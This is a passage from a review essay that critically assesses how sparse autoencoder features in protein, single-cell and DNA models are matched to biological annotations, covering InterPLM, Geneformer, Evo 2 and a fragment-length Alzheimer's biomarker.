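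2 × 1 × 0.011 / 1.011 ≈ 0.02

and the feature would count as unmatched. When recall counts domains, it is 45/45, and F1 rises to 1.

The new count uses a loose standard for a match. If a feature is active on at least one residue in every domain annotated with a concept, its F1 exceeds 0.5 once its precision exceeds one third, so nearly two-thirds of the residues where a "matched" feature is active may lie outside the concept. A feature can also get a perfect score without covering the whole domain. The label "tyrosine recombinase" identifies the proteins that contain the two positions, but not what is special about those positions.

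In the layer with the most matches, Simon and Zou report 2,548 features that match a concept. Across layers, the features cover up to 143 concepts. When they scored ESM-2's neurons the same way, at most 46 per layer matched, covering 15 concepts. They state that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of the features, although 2,548 out of 10,240 is about 25%. Their scoring procedure counts pairs of a feature and a concept, so the 2,548 may include a feature twice if it matches two concepts. Even if 25% is right, about three-quarters of the features match no Swiss-Prot concept.

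Simon and Zou also shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained SAEs on the scrambled model. None of the resulting features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds matched single amino acid types. The Swiss-Prot matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 has learned. But an SAE can find consistent features even in a scrambled network, because the activations still reflect the input. The control doesn't show which unmatched features in the real model reflect the input rather than anything ESM-2 learned.

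### What a failed match can mean

A feature may match no annotation because the database lacks a label for it, because it is finer or coarser than the annotation, because it mixes several patterns, because it is an artefact, or because biologists don't have the concept.

Missing labels are easiest to see in features that match an existing annotation. One InterPLM feature is active on a single residue in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had the Nudix box annotation in Swiss-Prot. In the unlabelled protein, the sequence around the active residue closely resembled the labelled motifs, and another database, InterPro, already listed a Nudix motif for that protein. A second feature revealed a similar missing label for a domain called peptidase S1.

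Gaps like these can also make a whole feature fail the test. Suppose a feature is active on one residue in each of 100 proteins, including all 30 that have a certain domain label. Its precision is 0.3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.46. If ten of the other 70 proteins have the domain but not the label, adding those labels raises the precision to 0.4 and the F1 to 0.57, and the same feature would then match.

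Some familiar concepts were not among the 433. Simon and Zou left out annotations that were too rare to test, and they didn't use Swiss-Prot's records of DNA-binding regions or of the segments that cross cell membranes. The list also lacked the amino acids themselves, although one feature identifies glycine with an F1 of 0.995.

Counting recall by domain helps features that are finer than the annotation, but not coarser ones. Three InterPLM features match the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, which are proteins in the outer membranes of bacteria. One is active almost exclusively on these receptors and has an F1 of 0.998. The other two have F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611 because they are also active on other barrel-shaped proteins, which lowers their precision. A feature for an even wider range of barrel-shaped proteins could score below 0.5, even though biologists have a name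 for the shape.

Features that mix concepts can fail to match an annotation for a similar reason. A feature that is equally active on three unrelated kinds of domain has a precision of one third for each. Its F1 can't exceed 0.5, so it matches none of them. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that single features in protein SAEs often combine several concepts. They use annotations during training so that some features correspond to known concepts, and leave the rest free for unknown ones. They found that the SAE tended to rely on the free features when rebuilding activations, so they had to force the labelled ones to contribute. Their method gives cleaner features for concepts that biologists can already name, but the free features still learn without labels and may be just as mixed as before.

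A concept can also be spread over many features. The forum post *Weird features in protein LLMs* describes a repeating pattern in a protein model's activations along an alpha helix, a common spiral structure, in which every seventh residue has a distinct representation. The whole pattern, rather than any single direction, seems to define the helix. An investigator who looked at one SAE feature at a time would see only part of the pattern, as with the features for the last digit of a year.

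### Two unmatched cases

InterPLM also includes features that match no Swiss-Prot concept but make sense on inspection. Simon and Zou grouped features whose directions were similar and found a cluster of three unmatched features for glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. On one bacterial enzyme, all three were active at nearby but different positions. They also differed in which enzymes activated them most strongly, and one was hardly active on the proteins that most strongly activated the other two.

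Most of the proteins that activate one such feature have no labelled binding sites, though the text of their entries identifies them as glycosyltransferases. One protein does have labelled sites, on residues next to those where the feature activates. Simon and Zou used these labels to propose where the other proteins bind a sugar-carrying molecule and a magnesium ion. They say that validating these proposals will take further work.

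Another unmatched feature is active on the hexapeptide beta helix, in which repeated units of six residues wind the chain into a coil. This helix occurs in proteins with quite different functions, and Swiss-Prot has no annotation for it.

None of these cases gave biologists a new concept. The Nudix motif was already known, and although one protein's Swiss-Prot entry omitted it, InterPro recorded that the protein contained it. The hexapeptide helix was missing from Swiss-Prot's annotations but had an established name. Biologists also knew about glycosyltransferases and the molecules they bind, although the exact binding sites in particular proteins would be new facts if experiments confirmed them. Simon and Zou write of "potentially new protein motifs", a hedge that suits this kind of evidence.

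Even a feature that represents a new motif may not mark a shared function. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mainly store patterns of residues that evolve together. Related proteins inherit many such patterns from a common ancestor, so a feature could be active at the same positions throughout a family because of ancestry alone. Common ancestry is a less likely explanation if the feature is also active in unrelated proteins.

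### Descriptions instead of matches

Simon and Zou used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe features without a match. They chose 1,200 features at random and gave Claude a table for each one, listing proteins on which the feature was strong, weak or inactive, the positions where it was active, and each protein's Swiss-Prot annotations. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used that description to predict the feature's highest strength in proteins that weren't in the table.

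The median correlation between the predicted and actual strengths was 0.72. The description of one Nudix motif feature scored 0.98, and that of one unmatched glycosyltransferase feature scored 0.80. How well a feature matched Swiss-Prot correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well its description scored. Many of the unmatched features therefore have useful descriptions in words that biologists already use.

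But an unfamiliar concept could go unnoticed in this test. Claude had to predict only one number per protein, so a description such as "active in glycosyltransferases" could do well without identifying the right residues. Claude also saw the name, family and recorded functions of each new protein, which help much more if the feature follows a known family than if it follows something nobody has recorded. The description of the hexapeptide feature scored lower than those of two features for well-known motifs, and Simon and Zou suggest this is because its proteins have such varied functions. They also left out features that activated strongly on fewer than 20 proteins, which would exclude a very rare pattern.

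### Why the share of labelled features varies

Later studies report very different shares of labelled features, partly because they use different models, but more because they define a label differently.

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, trained a general-purpose language model, Qwen3-8B, to predict protein structures from the activations of a protein model called ESM-C. The trained model also stores values for each residue that it can use when answering questions about the protein, and Lu and colleagues call these values its memory. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on this memory and, for comparison, on the ESM-C activations. They compared the features with 562 concepts that apply to residues and 8,714 that apply to whole proteins.

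Lu and colleagues labeled a feature with a concept only if it predicted that concept in held-out proteins better than an untrained SAE of the same size, applied to the same protein model. Under this rule, 13.7% of the features had labels, compared with 1.1% in the untrained SAE. InterPLM has a complementary control, in which Simon and Zou scrambled the protein model and trained the SAE as usual.

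In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) used the same small version of ESM-2 as InterPLM, but looked for labels in the shape of the protein. For each residue, they calculated 44 numbers from the stretch of 21 residues centred on it. Most describe the backbone, for example how sharply it bends and twists and which distant residues it touches. A few describe the mix of amino acids. For each feature, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature is active.

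A feature counted as labelled if the classifier did significantly better on the real activations than on activations shuffled within each protein, after a correction for testing thousands of features. By this standard, 84% to 94% of the features could be labelled using geometry, depending on the layer, and 42% to 68% using InterPro annotations compared residue by residue.

| SAE trained on | What counts as a label | Share labelled |
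|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, all layers (Simon and Zou) | F1 above 0.5 with a Swiss-Prot concept | under 20% |
| RumiFold's memory (Lu and colleagues) | Better than an untrained dictionary | 13.7% |
| ESM-C (Lu and colleagues) | Better than an untrained dictionary | 21.3% |
| ESM-2, layer 4 (Setlur and colleagues) | InterPro annotation, better than shuffled | 61.5% |
| ESM-2, layer 4 (Setlur and colleagues) | Geometry, better than shuffled | 92.8% |
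| ESM-2, layer 4 (Setlur and colleagues) | Geometry, better than shuffled and scoring at least 0.3 | about 17% |

The last two rows come from the same classifiers. Setlur and colleagues score them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect predictions. A typical feature is active on about 1% of a protein's residues, so guessing scores about 0.01, and a classifier can do significantly better than that but still predict poorly. Of the features with a geometric label, 95% scored below 0.3 in layer 2, 82% in layer 4 and 92% in layer 6. Shuffling probably also makes the test too easy to pass, because active residues often sit next to each other and shuffling scatters them.

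Most features in ESM-2 have some relation to local shape, as one would expect if shape has anything to do with which amino acids occur where. That is not enough to say that geometry explains nearly all of them. Setlur and colleagues themselves concentrate on the labels that score above 0.3.

Those better labels can be informative. Setlur and colleagues examined four features that all had the same InterPro label, for a domain found in histidine kinases and in the protein HSP90. On one protein, each was active on a different part of the domain, such as the middle of a region rich in helices or the segments connecting two such regions. For another feature, only the geometric method accurately described where it was active. That description is a classifier, so a biologist would still have to look at the structures to say what the feature responds to. The classifier also uses measurements that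 biologists already use, so it would most likely describe a new combination of familiar properties.

Geometric labels don't depend on anyone having studied the protein. Setlur and colleagues applied their classifiers to 50,000 families of proteins known only from DNA in environmental samples, most of which have no annotations. In layer 6, 420 features had a median score above 0.5 on such proteins. But AlphaFold predicted most of the structures, and they acknowledge that using one model's predictions to interpret another may be circular. They repeated the analysis on a small set of experimentally determined structures.

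A higher share of labelled features doesn't necessarily mean that an SAE has captured more biology. ESM-C had the higher share in Lu and colleagues' comparison, but many of its labelled features detect whole protein families, and several features can carry the same label. RumiFold's memory had fewer labelled features, yet 19 of 69 kinds of active site and 35 of 141 kinds of binding site had a feature of their own, compared with 7 and 17 in ESM-C. Lu and colleagues treat a missing annotation as a negative example, so they regard their label scores as lower bounds.

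### Evidence from experiments

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams et al. (2025) hypothesise that some features with no known function play a part in unknown mechanisms, because they help predict a property of proteins. Such predictive value is a better reason to study a feature than the lack of a matching annotation alone, but the feature may represent something that only occurs alongside the cause of the property.

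Some tests need only a computer. Simon and Zou studied three features that are active on every third residue in collagen-like proteins, where glycine recurs at that interval. When they raised the features at one glycine and hid the residue three places later, ESM-2 gave a higher probability to glycine at the hidden position. Features for glycine in general had no such effect at a distance. In a larger test, Setlur and colleagues switched off 200 features one at a time, across 947 proteins, and measured changes in ESM-2's predictions of which residues touch. For many features, the property described by the geometric label changed more than it did when they switched off comparable features. Both results are evidence that ESM-2 uses the features, but they don't show that its predictions about real proteins are right.

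That requires changing a protein and measuring what happens. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for features linked to heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Features associated with high melting temperatures pointed to known causes of stability, such as bonds between sulfur atoms, and also to "previously uncharacterized candidate stabilizing residues". A laboratory could replace those residues and see whether the nanobody melts at a lower temperature. Heat resistance is a familiar concept, so a positive result would be a new connection, as in the earlier example of the cold May and the bruised apples.

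Researchers can also use existing data from deep mutational scanning, in which a laboratory makes many variants of a protein and measures how well each one works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared such data with features that match known annotations, such as a binding site for ATP, the molecule that powers much of a cell's chemistry. The more positions at which a mutation lowered a feature's activation, the more function the protein had lost. Researchers could repeat this comparison with unmatched features, since it doesn't require a feature to have a name. They would need to account for how strongly evolution has conserved each residue, because mutations at conserved positions tend to do more damage anyway.

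Lu and colleagues checked RumiFold against earlier experiments. Biologists didn't know what the human protein TMEM68 does until 2023, when two groups showed that it makes a kind of fat and that it stops working if one residue, His130, is changed. Lu and colleagues had kept TMEM68 and its close relatives out of most of the training. When RumiFold predicted the protein's function, it drew more heavily on His130 than on any of the other 323 residues. Erasing that residue from its memory lowered the probability that RumiFold would label the protein an enzyme from 0.85 to 0.65. Lu and colleagues don't claim this as a discovery, since a comparison with related enzymes would have suggested the same residue. TMEM68 was also a single, selected case, and across 369 other enzymes the residues RumiFold drew on were a poor guide to the annotated active sites.

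They also report an untested prediction from RumiFold's written output that the mouse protein DORIP1, whose role as an enzyme is not established, could cut other proteins. The answer depended mainly on two residues that are far apart in the chain but close together in the predicted structure, as they would be in an active site. However, a separate classifier built on the same model gave that function a low score. This lead came from erasing residues, not from an SAE feature, and biologists already know the function well.

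## Unmatched features in genome, cell and blood-DNA models

Besides their catalogues for proteins, biologists have lists of genes that work together in cells, for example to copy DNA before a cell divides. Researchers can compare these lists with the features of single-cell models, which learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells.

Two of these models, Geneformer and scGPT, were trained on about 30 million and 33 million cells, respectively. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives the measured values. At each layer, both compute one activation for every gene in the cell, so an SAE feature has a strength for each gene.

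### An atlas of 107,000 features

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) trained a TopK SAE on every layer of both models. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activation has dimensions, with 32 features active at a time.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Numbers in each activation | 1,152 | 512 |
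| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Cells used to train the SAEs | 2,000 from one leukaemia cell line | 3,000 from the immune system, kidney and lung |
| Features that were ever active | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features with an annotation | 43,241 (52.4%) | 7,595 (31.0%) |

Kendiukhov writes that Geneformer represents "at least 82,525 biological concepts", a total that mostly reflects the dictionary size he chose. His 18 dictionaries of 4,608 features add up to 82,944 features, and all but 419 of those were active at some point.

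To annotate a feature, he took the 20 genes on which it was strongest on average and checked whether unexpectedly many shared a label in any of five databases. If a database gives one label to 200 of 20,000 genes, 20 genes picked at random would include six or more of those 200 only about once in 29 million tries. A feature with six of them would therefore get the label, even though its other 14 genes might have nothing to do with that label. The annotated Geneformer features have nearly eight labels each on average, so an annotation often doesn't pick out one concept.

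As with proteins, a missing annotation is not conclusive evidence of unfamiliar biology. scGPT's lower share also does not show that it holds more unfamiliar biology. Kendiukhov suggests that the way scGPT takes in gene activity may lower the share. The two sets of SAEs were also trained on different kinds of cells.

### What "novel" means in the atlas

The atlas classifies 82,336 of Geneformer's 82,525 features (99.8%) as "novel". This means only that a feature's direction isn't close to any of the layer's 50 main axes, not that it represents new biology. Kendiukhov found these axes by singular value decomposition, which gives the same axes as PCA when the average activation is zero. A feature counted as close if the cosine of the angle between its direction and an axis was above 0.7.

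The databases already contain annotations for more than half (52.5%) of the "novel" features, but for only 27 of the 189 features that lined up with an axis.

Nearly all the features would have counted as novel whatever Geneformer had learned. Suppose a layer's 4,608 feature directions are spread evenly through its 1,152-dimensional space, as Kendiukhov reports they nearly are. The squared cosines between one axis and all the features then add up to 4,608/1,152, or 4. A feature close to the axis contributes at least 0.49 to that total, so each axis can have at most eight such features, and 50 axes can have at most 400. The other 91% must be "novel". The comparison shows that looking only at the main axes would miss most of what the SAE finds, but it doesn't measure what biologists know.

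### Two tests of the features without annotations

Kendiukhov looked more closely at the unannotated features in four of Geneformer's layers, where they made up 41% to 53% of the features, to find out whether they were noise or biology that the databases don't cover.

In the first test, he grouped unannotated features that had similar lists of 20 genes. He measured similarity by dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one, so two lists that share ten genes score 10/30. Only 2% to 3% of the features formed groups. Some groups contained genes for the proteins in ribosomes, which build proteins, or genes for assembling parts of mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Biologists know both well, so even the clearest groups include familiar concepts that the annotation test missed.

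The low percentage doesn't show that the rest are noise. SAE training does little to favor learning several features for the same genes, so a good feature for an unfamiliar group of genes could easily be the only one for that group.

The second test checked whether unannotated features are active together with annotated ones. For each pair of features, Kendiukhov compared how often both were active with how often this would happen by chance, using the same kind of log ratio as Huh and colleagues. He then used an algorithm to group features that tend to be active together into modules. Between 95% and 98.5% of the unannotated features shared a module with annotated ones.

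Kendiukhov gives three reasons why this evidence is weak. Each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, which cover 96% to 99.5% of all its features, so almost any feature would share a module with annotated features. Features may also be active together because they share a statistical property, such as being common, and not because of shared biology. Finally, he didn't test any of the unannotated features by disturbing real cells. He concludes that most of them are probably not random noise, but that this doesn't make them biologically meaningful.

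In his figures for the first layer, 99.3% of all features belong to a module, compared with 98.4% of the unannotated ones. The gap is small, but unannotated features have the lower rate in all four layers. Of the 274 features that belong to no module in these layers, 236 have no annotation. Someone looking for unrecorded biology could start with these 236, though noise may also be more common among them.

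### Switching off features and silencing genes

To test whether Geneformer uses its features, Kendiukhov set 50 of them to zero, one at a time, at layer 11. For each one, he compared the change in the model's output for genes with the feature's label to the change for all other genes. The ratio of the first change to the second had a median of 2.36 and was above 2 for 30 features.

A feature for holding back cell differentiation, the process by which cells become specialised, has the highest ratio, 114.5, mainly because the output for the other genes hardly changed. A feature for the structure that pulls chromosomes apart during cell division changed the output for its own genes more than 13 times as much, but its ratio was only 7.6.

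The same experiment on scGPT found no effect. The median ratio was 0.98, and no feature reached 2. Kendiukhov hadn't saved the original measurements of gene activity, so he gave scGPT a value of 1 for every gene, and he thinks this weakened the effect. The result is therefore poor evidence for or against an effect in scGPT.

All 50 Geneformer features tested had many annotations, because the method needs a label to decide which genes to compare. The results therefore don't cover unannotated features. Researchers could test those by using the genes on which a feature is strongest instead of the labelled ones. Kendiukhov's follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), traces the effects of every active feature at one layer, so it doesn't depend on labels in the same way, but it isn't an independent check.

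Another test used real cells in which other researchers had turned down one gene at a time. Kendiukhov chose 100 of these genes, 48 of which code for transcription factors, proteins that control how active other genes are. If Geneformer had learned which genes a transcription factor controls, turning the factor down should change features that are strong on those genes. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes, but only 3 of the 48 transcription factors had changed features that matched the genes they are known to control.

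The leukaemia cells might have been too uniform for the SAE to learn such features, so Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture of these cells and cells from other tissues. The best layer matched 5 of the 48, none of them among the original three. He concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not in the SAE. The test doesn't rule out the SAE, because he changed the training data but kept the same type of SAE, dictionary size and number of active features. He acknowledges that his list of known controls contains only a fraction of the real ones.

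Still, the result is consistent with an SAE learning from patterns that occur together. Two genes may be active in the same cells because one controls the other, because a third controls both, or because both are needed when a cell divides. An unmatched feature in Geneformer is most likely an unfamiliar group of genes active together. A biologist would have to reduce each gene's activity separately to find out whether any of them controls the others.

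### Evo 2 and the prophage feature

Evo 2 is a DNA model from the nonprofit Arc Institute. It learned by predicting the next letter in the genomes of bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Brixi and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint and published the study in 2026. The interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs on Evo 2 and described the work in *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025).

Goodfire used a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the *kB* largest strengths across a batch of *B* inputs instead of the *k* largest for each input. A complicated stretch of DNA can therefore have more active features than a simple one. The dictionary for layer 26 has 32,768 features.

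Goodfire compared the features with known elements, using the same kind of F1 score as InterPLM. Some features matched coding sequences, which contain the instructions for proteins. Others matched the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene, or genes for RNA molecules that help to build proteins. Some matched alpha helices and beta sheets, which are shapes in the finished protein, not in the DNA. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (Guan, He and Zhang, 2025) reports features for single DNA letters and known binding sites in a much smaller model.

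These matches show that the dictionary contains a good deal of known biology, but not what the remaining features represent. The choice of layer may also have favoured familiar features. Goodfire trained SAEs on several layers and concentrated on layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically interesting on first inspection.

One Evo 2 feature, f/19746, is associated with prophages, the DNA of viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. Bacteria also keep short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, in parts of the genome called CRISPR arrays, and use them to recognise the same viruses later. ScienceBlog reported that an Evo 2 feature is active on these spacers, and took this to mean that the model had learned their connection with viruses. But a feature that responds to viral sequences could be active on spacers because they come from viral DNA, even if the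 model had learned nothing about what bacteria use them for.

Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested f/19746 on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active almost only on the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in unrelated regions. After smoothing, it scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations with labelled examples scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored 0.11 higher than the classifier.

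When a feature is active where there is no annotation, it may be responding to a prophage that biologists missed. The benchmark gives some idea of how often such regions are viral, although its regions came from many genome models together and not from this feature. At least two models flagged each of 305 unannotated regions, and Lindsey and colleagues examined the genes in each. They judged 22 regions to be likely viral DNA, 92 to be possible candidates and 113 to be weak ones. Another 47 were probably other kinds of mobile DNA, and 31 were unlikely to be viral.

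One of the 22 was a region of about 44,000 letters with 24 genes for tasks such as building a virus's head and tail. This evidence comes from comparing sequences, so a laboratory would still have to show that the region can produce a virus. Even if it can, the finding would only add a missing label for a concept biologists already have.

f/19746 may also respond to the many regions of mobile DNA. If so, some of its apparent errors would be correct, and "mobile DNA", also a familiar concept, may describe it more accurately than "prophage".

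As in language models, SAE features are weaker detectors than probes. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) looked for bacterial genes that confer antibiotic resistance. Their best probe had an AUC of 0.977. They also found SAE features associated with resistance, but these were less consistent, and they had selected and displayed them on the same data.

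Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* that single features in genome models often represent fragments or mixtures of concepts, and that most interpretations rest on indirect evidence, such as overlap with annotations. A more direct test would be to alter the DNA sequence given to the model and see how the feature's activation changes.

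### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on these fragments and on DNA from intact cells. The training data also recorded methylation, small chemical tags on the DNA that affect how a cell uses its genes.

Prima Mente then used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease in blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with it. A second network combined Pleiades's activations for a person's DNA fragments, first within each of many regions of the genome and then across regions, to predict whether that person had the disease.

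Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), written with Prima Mente, describes how the two companies looked for the basis of these predictions. They first probed Pleiades for properties they already had in mind. Its last layer contained accurate information about each fragment's methylation and length, but less about where in the genome the fragment came from.

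Next they trained an SAE on the same layer. They estimated each feature's contribution to the predictions from how fast the classifier's output changes with the feature's strength. Nine features accounted for most of the classification, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

A probe for length already existed, so the SAE didn't find an unnamed property. It did add evidence about which known properties the classifier relied on. That evidence is an estimate, and the features could instead be tracking something correlated with length. It isn't surprising that nine features divide up one continuous quantity, since SAEs split calendar years in much the same way.

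The lengths also formed a U-shaped curve in the activations. The researchers measured how sharply it bends at each length and highlighted 147 and 167 letters. About 147 letters of DNA wrap around a nucleosome, one of the protein spools on which cells store DNA, and the stretch linking it to the next spool adds about 20 more. But Goodfire describes the bend at 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another, so the curve only weakly supports any claim about that length.

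### A simple model and a second group of patients

To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions. This gave 2,478 measurements for only 81 people, so many would separate the two groups by chance. They drew 100 random resamples of the Oxford data, kept the 11 measurements that their procedure selected in at least 90 resamples, and used these to fit a logistic regression.

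They tested this model on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, who differed in age from the Oxford group and had been diagnosed by a different method. They also built models from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from. The table shows the AUROC (another name for the AUC) in the second cohort.

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
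| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With only 25 people, one patient can change the AUROC considerably. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, there would be 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the model ranked about 122 of them correctly. If it instead ranked one patient below all the healthy people rather than above them, it would get 13 more pairs wrong, and the AUROC would fall to about 0.70.

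Fragment length did better than chance, and luck in choosing the 11 measurements can't easily explain that, because the researchers chose them using only the Oxford data. The evidence that length works better than methylation is weaker. The two confidence intervals overlap from 0.56 to 0.79, and the researchers would need many more people to establish a difference.

The final classifier scored 0.51 when tested on people with Parkinson's disease, which Goodfire takes as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. It may be, but a classifier can also fail on new data because the samples were collected or processed differently. A study that recruited patients with each disease and handled all their blood the same way would be a better test.

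Goodfire acknowledges that the sample is small and comes from a limited population, and that length may predict the diagnosis because of a confounding factor rather than the disease itself. The simple model can't show which explanation is right, because it would rely on such a factor just as readily as Pleiades would. Larger studies were under way when the companies published their results in January 2026.

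### How new the Alzheimer's finding is

The length of DNA fragments in blood was a familiar measurement. *Computational Methods and Challenges in Cell-Free DNA Analysis for Multi-Cancer Early Detection* (2026) explains that tumour DNA tends to break into shorter fragments, which helps distinguish cancer patients from healthy people. *The SChISM study* (2025) used the distribution of fragment lengths to predict whether advanced cancers would progress during immunotherapy.

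Goodfire and Prima Mente claim that the use for Alzheimer's is new, writing that its "systematic application to AD has not been explored" and citing reviews of blood DNA in neurology from 2023 and 2025. This is their own judgement of the literature, and they also built and interpreted the model. If they are right, only the connection to Alzheimer's is new, and the case closely resembles the imagined diagnostic model that uses an old blood measurement to detect a different disease.

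Someone who knew that cancer researchers use fragment length could have tested the connection without Pleiades, by calculating the same measurements from the blood samples and running the same selection procedure, and would have obtained the same AUROC of 0.78. Goodfire therefore makes a modest claim for interpretability. It calls the method "hypothesis triage", meaning that the network helped researchers decide which of many possible measurements to try first. One success doesn't show how well the network does this. Researchers would have to count how many of its suggestions hold up in new patients, and do the same for specialists' suggestions.

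## Naming a feature when no word fits

Goodfire and Prima Mente could report their Alzheimer's finding in ordinary words because the term "fragment length" already existed. Most SAE features have only a number until a language model writes a label for them.

### How a language model labels a feature

A labelling model describes how inputs that activate the feature strongly differ from those that activate it weakly, as in HypotheSAEs and InterPLM. Researchers then score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict the feature's activation on new inputs.

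Language models can label a whole dictionary of features cheaply. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found that the labels resembled those people wrote. Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and current models probably write better labels.

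A low score doesn't show whether a feature corresponds to a concept. Suppose the packing-house manager tests labels for two features on 1,000 new photographs. The first feature responds to bruises and to the shadow of the stem, and its label is "dark patches". The second responds only to the mottling, and its label is "dull skin". Only the second feature corresponds to a concept. Each feature is active on 100 photographs, and its label fits those 100 and another 100, so both labels have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

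A feature may also represent only part of a concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) give the example of birds with a striped belly, which an SAE may represent with one feature for stripes and another for bellies. They look for small groups of features that together match an annotated property, and subtract the score that an untrained SAE gets from the same search. They then check whether the group responds to pairs of artificial images that differ only in that property. This method can recover a concept split across several features if someone has annotated the concept. But because they define interpretability as agreement with human-annotated concepts, even a perfect feature for mottling would not raise an SAE's score if mottling had not been annotated.

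To tell a mixture from a concept without a name, researchers need a test that doesn't use words, such as Laina and colleagues' learnability task. For proteins, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) combines database matching and machine-written descriptions with a comparison of structures. The comparison aligns the local structures where a feature is active to see whether they share a consistent shape. A feature could pass even if nobody could describe that shape.

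### A dictionary in which every feature has a label

The opposite mistake is to label every feature. The research organisation Biohub has trained SAEs on ESMC, the family of protein models that supplied RumiFold's activations. The SAE it has studied most has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at each residue. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of GPT-5 agents wrote a biological description of every feature.

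Hu and colleagues list the features by category, including 3,096 for structural motifs, 2,984 for sites that bind other molecules and 1,189 for catalytic functions. Their named categories cover 16,113 features, and the remaining 271, or 1.7%, are listed under "others". Even if the agents marked all 271 as unexplained, they assigned more than 98% of the dictionary to familiar kinds of biology. Lu and colleagues could label only 21.3% of an ESM-C dictionary of the same size, probably in large part because they used a stricter standard.

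Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* says its labelling process "maps features onto known biology from protein databases". If a feature follows a motif that nobody has noticed, the agents will probably describe the nearest thing on record, such as the family its proteins belong to, and if they must always return a label, they cannot report that none fits.

It is unclear how well the labels predict activation. Neither the model card, Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, nor the code repository gives a score for them. The card describes the labels as "agent-generated" and refers readers to a preprint for more about the SAEs.

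Hu and colleagues tested the features but did little to test the labels. They used the features to sort 974 proteins from bacteria and archaea into 161 classes of enzyme. A linear classifier that used only each protein's 64 most active features was right 78.9% of the time, close to the 80.5% achieved by BLASTp, a standard tool for finding similar sequences. The classifier didn't use the labels, so its accuracy would have been the same if they had all been wrong.

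They also read the labels of the features that best distinguished each broad type of enzyme. For hydrolases, which use water to split molecules, the top feature's label describes an arrangement of residues that many hydrolases use. This is reassuring, but the agents may have inferred the label from the kind of protein, because they drew on protein databases and the test proteins came from Swiss-Prot. The feature is also a weak indicator, since its mutual information with enzyme type (0.025) is at most about 5% of the uncertainty over whether a protein is a hydrolase.

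A better test would use the descriptions to predict something. In *Behind the Model*, an interview published by the software company Benchling, ESMC's first author, Sal Candido, says agents can make "pretty good" guesses about an unstudied protein's function from the descriptions of its active features, though this result isn't in the paper. To find out whether the descriptions help, Biohub could give other agents the same proteins with shuffled descriptions and have a laboratory check both sets of guesses. It could also let the labelling agents answer "no label fits" and see whether they give that answer for proteins grouped at random.

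### Codes, contrasts and long descriptions

The most cautious name for a feature is a code with a few typical examples. Goodfire's f/19746, for example, stays correct whether the feature turns out to detect prophages or mobile DNA in general. But readers have to work out the pattern from the examples, which can be harder than reading a short description, as it was with Laina and colleagues' blurry photographs. The examples should include inputs that activate the feature only moderately, because those that activate it most strongly may all be of one special kind.

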